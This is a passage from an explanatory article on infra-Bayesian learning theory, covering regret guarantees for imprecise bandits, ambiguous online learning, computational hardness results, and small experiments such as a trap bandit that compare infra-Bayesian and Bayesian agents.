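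Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, offers a compromise by separating what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe, which depends partly on that person's cognitive capacities. According to the encyclopedia, she holds that evidence always supports a precise credence, but that people with limited powers of reasoning need not have one. The encyclopedia also includes the objection that this explains only the imprecision that comes from such limits, and doesn't show that ideal reasoners would always be precise. Kosoy and Appel's argument from realizability needs only the point both sides accept, that limited reasoners need not have precise credences. Their agent is too small to compute with an exact model of its environment, whatever credence the evidence would support for a reasoner without limits.

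## What do the learning guarantees and experiments show?

An agent that starts with several partial hypotheses has to learn which ones it can rely on. Learning theorists measure its success by regret, the payoff it loses relative to a benchmark. The usual benchmark is the best payoff achievable in the true environment, but the theorems on partial hypotheses use a lower one.

### Regret against a guarantee

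The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a payoff. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the version with credal sets as a game. Before the first round, an adversary picks a true hypothesis h* from a class that the learner knows. Each round then has three steps:

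1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in the credal set h*(x).
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives the payoff r(x, y).

The adversary can base his choice on everything that has happened so far. The guaranteed value of an arm is its smallest expected payoff over h*(x), and V* is the highest guaranteed value of any arm. The regret over T rounds is

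R = T × V* − (expected total payoff).

The learner thus competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do within it.

Suppose that under hypothesis A, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability at least 0.6, and arm 2 is unconstrained. The true probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2. A learner who plays arm 1 for 1,000 rounds has an expected total reward of 700. The benchmark is the 600 that hypothesis A guarantees, so her expected regret is −100, even though her expected reward from arm 2 would have been 900.

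This standard is stricter than it sounds because an environment can satisfy several hypotheses at once. If the class also contains hypothesis B, that arm 2 gives a reward with probability at least 0.85, then B is true as well, and a learner with low regret under every true hypothesis must eventually average a reward of about 0.85 per round. Appel and Kosoy (2025) note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that, in general, such a learner does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. They don't compare the learner with the best action in hindsight because, in some families of problems with several steps, regret of that kind must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

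A learner can have low regret without identifying the true hypothesis. If arm 1 always gives a reward with probability 0.7, she can't tell whether the adversary could have lowered it to 0.6, but not knowing doesn't increase her regret. At least one hypothesis in the class must still be true, which is a weaker form of realizability because the hypotheses can be partial.

### The complaint in 2023

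In its first few years, infra-Bayesianism had few theorems of this kind. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* compares what the two theories can prove about agents in general environments. In 2023 its author also published a broader, mostly critical review, after about three months of study. The review found many definitions and some conjectures, but very few properties that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI. It described the treatment of environments missing from the agent's list as an improvement of uncertain size, and praised the treatment of Newcomb's problem.

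The review also listed problems that the theory did not address. One was traps, actions that do irreversible harm, which an agent can't learn about by trying them. Another was that a prior broad enough for a general agent makes learning very slow. The reviewer's strongest objection was to infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose mathematics prevents an agent from assigning any computation a negative value. Such an agent would accept the creation of great suffering in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy regarded this as a serious problem, and her best answer at the time was that in a finite universe, suffering takes up room that something valuable could have used.

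One commenter objected that the Nirvana trick only returns the answer that the modeller put in. Kosoy replied that the proper test is whether an agent can learn. An ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in an arbitrary repeated Newcomb-type game. But an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the payoffs don't depend on what the agent would do after observations that never occur. She conceded that this was a standard for agents to meet, not a concrete algorithm. An agent can meet it by trying policies blindly, but she wanted algorithms that exploit regularities in the world and pointed to her forthcoming work on bandits.

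### Imprecise bandits

That work became Kosoy's 2024 thesis, which generalises known results about ordinary bandits. A standard method for those is the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB. It calculates an optimistic estimate of each arm's average payoff and plays the arm with the highest estimate. Either the arm is as good as the estimate, or the learner gets evidence that lowers it, which can't happen too often. For payoffs between −1 and 1, k arms and N rounds, the regret is at most

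8√(kN ln N) + 3k.

With two arms, this bound allows an average loss of 0.34 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.04 over a million. No algorithm can do much better in general, because every algorithm has a regret of at least √(kN)/10 in some environment.

These bounds are useless when there are infinitely many arms, so Kosoy assumes a linear structure. Arms and outcomes are points in finite-dimensional spaces, and each hypothesis requires the average outcome to satisfy a set of linear equations. In the earlier traffic example, the predictable total number of trips gives one equation with two unknowns, and the adversary chooses how the total is split.

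Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, applies the optimism of UCB to guaranteed values. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as in the ordinary linear case. With a suitable gap between the best option and the rest, the regret grows only logarithmically. The bounds also depend on the dimension of the hypothesis class and on two numbers, S and R, that describe its geometry. Kosoy proves lower bounds in special cases to show how regret scales with each of these three quantities.

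S measures how sharply the equations cut the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible average outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis restricts them to the segment where a line crosses the disc. The adversary will usually pick one end of this segment. If the line passes through the centre, the segment has length 2, and shifting the line by 0.01 hardly changes this. If the line is 0.99 from the centre, the segment has length 0.28, and shifting the line outwards by 0.01 reduces it to 0. A tiny error in the position of such a line can therefore cause a large error in the guaranteed payoff. The regret bound grows as S approaches 0, the case in which the line only touches the disc.

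### Sequences of decisions

Appel and Kosoy drop the linear structure and let a model be any function from actions to credal sets. An action can be a whole policy for an episode of many steps, so their theory also covers episodic reinforcement learning. The theory extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much regret a learner must risk when the models that remain plausible have different best actions.

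The learning guarantees use a measure of how well a model M fits the learner's current estimate M̄. This measure has to be asymmetric, because a large credal set can contain every distribution in a smaller one. The distance from a credal set C to a credal set C′ is defined as the largest distance from any distribution in C to the nearest distribution in C′. For example, the distance from "the coin is fair" to "heads has probability between 0.4 and 0.6" is 0, but the distance in the other direction is positive.

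Let V(M) be the payoff that M guarantees, f(a) the payoff that the current estimate promises for action a, and d(M, a) the distance from the estimate to M for that action. The learner chooses a distribution p over actions, and an opponent then chooses a measure μ over models. Their "fuzzy" coefficient is

min over p, max over μ of E[V(M) − f(a)], provided that E[d(M, a)²] ≤ ε².

The measure μ may have a total mass below 1, as Carla's credences do. This replaces a sharp cutoff with a gradual one. If a model's squared distance is 2ε², the opponent can still give it a mass of 0.5, so half of the regret against it counts. The missing mass gives distant models less influence and is unrelated to the agent's beliefs about the world.

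In each round, the algorithm updates its estimate and plays the distribution p that attains the minimum. Estimation is the difficult part because an estimate can be accurate and still too optimistic. Suppose the true model lets the probability of heads lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, heads pays 1, and the adversary always uses 0.4. An estimate of 0.8 lies inside the credal set, so its distance from the true model is 0, but it overstates the expected payoff by 0.4 in every round. Appel and Kosoy therefore bound inaccuracy and optimism separately, and produce their estimates by imitating a prediction market, in which traders could profit by betting against a forecast that stayed at 0.8.

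The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine which model classes allow regret to grow as T raised to a power below 1. In the linear bandit problem, the upper bound scales with the dimension Z of the model class, where an earlier bound scaled with Z². For reinforcement learning with n states, k actions and T episodes of ℓ steps, the upper bound improves from ℓ²(nkT²)^(1/3) to ℓ√(n³kT), ignoring logarithms.

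The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states. If we also ignore constant factors, it is smaller only when T exceeds n⁷k/ℓ⁶. With 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, that means more than 400 million episodes. The algorithm is not computationally efficient. And since each episode starts afresh, the result doesn't address the 2023 complaint about traps, in which one mistake would spoil everything that follows.

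### Predicting with sets of labels

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a simpler problem without probabilities. In each round, a learner sees a case x, predicts a set of labels α, and then sees the actual label y. The true hypothesis h* gives a set of allowed labels for each case. A prediction is correct if

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

A prediction that leaves out the actual label is overconfident. One that includes a label the true hypothesis rules out is underconfident. For instance, if a file of Python code begins "2=", the next symbol has to be another "=", so predicting that any symbol may follow is underconfident. The requirement to avoid underconfidence stops the learner from always predicting every label, which would never be wrong but would be useless.

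Underconfident mistakes are hard to learn from because the learner doesn't notice them. Suppose each of n boxes shows 0 or 1 every time someone opens it. Under hypothesis k, box k always shows 1 and the others may show either number. A learner can predict {1} for each box until that box shows a 0, and {0, 1} from then on. If hypothesis k is true, she makes at most one mistake on each box other than box k, or n − 1 in total. Kosoy's results imply that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer over a long enough run. With 1,000 boxes, that is 999 mistakes, whereas a learner with 1,000 hypotheses in ordinary online learning can guarantee no more than 9.

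Kosoy proves that the number of mistakes the best learner makes over N rounds must either stay bounded, grow as √N up to logarithmic factors, or grow in proportion to N, depending on the class of hypotheses. In ordinary online learning, only the first and last are possible.

The box example shows where √N comes from. With infinitely many boxes, the learner can predict {0, 1} the first √N times each box appears, then switch to {1} if that box has shown only 1s. She makes at most √N underconfident mistakes, all on box k. She also makes at most one overconfident mistake on each box that appears more than √N times, and there are fewer than √N such boxes in N rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, she makes at most 200 mistakes.

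The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class and that there are finitely many labels. It also allows no noise, so a single label outside the allowed set refutes a hypothesis. Kosoy also measures success differently from the bandit papers, counting mistakes instead of lost payoffs.

### How much computation it takes

A regret bound is of little practical use if the learner can't compute which arm to play. Kosoy and Pathak give the first efficient algorithm for a class of linear robust bandits, their name for imprecise ones. Its running time is polynomial in the number of rounds and the size of the problem's description. The set of arms and the set of outcomes must each be a ball, the payoff must be linear, and the restrictions on average outcomes must not be nearly tangent to the outcome ball.

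Their simpler algorithm plays in blocks of n rounds:

1. It keeps a set of combinations of arm and average outcome that it considers possible, in the shape of an ellipsoid.
2. It picks the arm whose worst payoff over this set is highest. If the set contains no outcome at all for some arm, it picks that arm instead.
3. It plays the arm n times and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

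If the average lies inside, the payoff was about as good as predicted, and the block's regret is at most about √n. If it lies outside, the regret can be as high as n, but the learner has found something new, and this happens only about log n times. The total regret is about n log n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is near T^(2/3), and it then grows as T^(2/3).

A second algorithm reduces the regret to √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. It checks the average after every outcome and ends a block as soon as the evidence against its current set is strong enough. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret falls from 10,000 to 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak say that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from their notes, and that they wrote the appendix proofs over many iterations with AI models.

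Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. One change is to let the outcomes fill a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball. Excluding simplices is a significant restriction, because the probabilities of finitely many outcomes form a simplex. Another change is to let the arms fill a general polytope. In both cases, finding the arm with the best guarantee is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding that arm is easy but learning is still hard. With finitely many arms, an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits is efficient, but its regret grows with the number of arms.

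### An agent that runs

In a May 2026 workshop paper, Aryal and colleagues reported the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The learner stores only the corners of its set of a-measures, and updating never creates new corners. It can combine hypotheses by averaging them with prior weights or by pooling their a-measures without weights. It then compares a grid of policies by their worst-case value.

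The first experiment tests the code. With a single a-measure, the agent should behave exactly like a Bayesian agent. Both agents had the same hypotheses in four two-armed bandits. With matching random seeds, they made the same choices and had exactly the same regret.

In the second experiment, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round for unknown reasons, so past results don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per round. Its average reward falls short of the better arm's by at most 0.3 per round, which happens when arm 1's probability is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4. An agent that always plays arm 1 can fall short by 0.5, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

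Each Bayesian agent in this comparison puts all its credence in one corner of the permitted square. An agent certain that the arms' probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 would play arm 1. But Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the square would play arm 2, as the infra-Bayesian agent does, because the average probabilities are then 0.5 and 0.6. The experiment shows that a Bayesian needs a prior to act on these intervals and that a bad prior can hurt her, but not that reasonable Bayesians do worse. It also involves no learning, because the infra-Bayesian agent keeps playing arm 2 however well arm 1 has done.

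The third experiment is Newcomb's problem with the payoffs used earlier and a predictor who is right with probability α. On average, taking one box earns 10α and taking both earns 11(1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α, so the two are equal at α = 0.55. The simulated agent took both boxes when the accuracy was below 0.55 and one box when it was above, which is the best policy in each case. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also finds the best policy in several related games, some of which require random choices.

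This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on the policy, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that calculated each policy's expected reward from the same information would switch at the same point. The experiment doesn't test Kosoy's 2023 claim, which was about agents that learn in repeated games of this type.

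### The trap bandit

The fourth experiment does involve learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the better-paying arm has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary prior probabilities for which arm is which, but none for whether the world is safe. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both. Some are greedy and always play the arm that looks best, while others use Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true.

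| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
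| 0.01 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior, and far better than one whose prior is badly wrong. But when most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian.

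The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. The expected payoff of such a pull is 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3. The median regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to pulling the trapped arm once, and 960 to pulling it every round. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it in 99 of the 100 rounds.

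On the same assumptions, we can work out how wrong a prior has to be to do harm. Let q be a Bayesian's probability for a risky world. Once she knows which arm gives a reward more often, she expects 0.7 − 10q from it and 0.3 from the other, so she avoids it if q is above 0.04. A Bayesian who was unsure and started at 0.5 would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The Bayesians who failed started at 0.01 when 99% of worlds were risky. Aryal and colleagues don't report results for the opposite mistake, a prior of 0.99 when only 1% of worlds are risky. That prior would presumably have made a Bayesian as overcautious as maximin.

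In mostly safe worlds, a greedy Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 still does much better than the infra-Bayesian agent when they are compared by average regret. Averages include rare disasters, which medians can leave out. She loses about 600 in a typical risky world, but if only one world in a hundred is risky, this adds about 6 to her average regret.

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, whereas the theorems guarantee slower growth. Part of the difference arises because the trap experiment measures regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world. If "safe or risky" is a single imprecise hypothesis, someone who knows which arm is which is guaranteed only 0.3 a round, and the agent earns that in almost every round. By the standard of the bandit theorems, then, most of its losses in a safe world don't count as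 regret. They would count only if one added the more precise hypothesis that the world is safe, which the agent could test only by pulling the arm that may be trapped.
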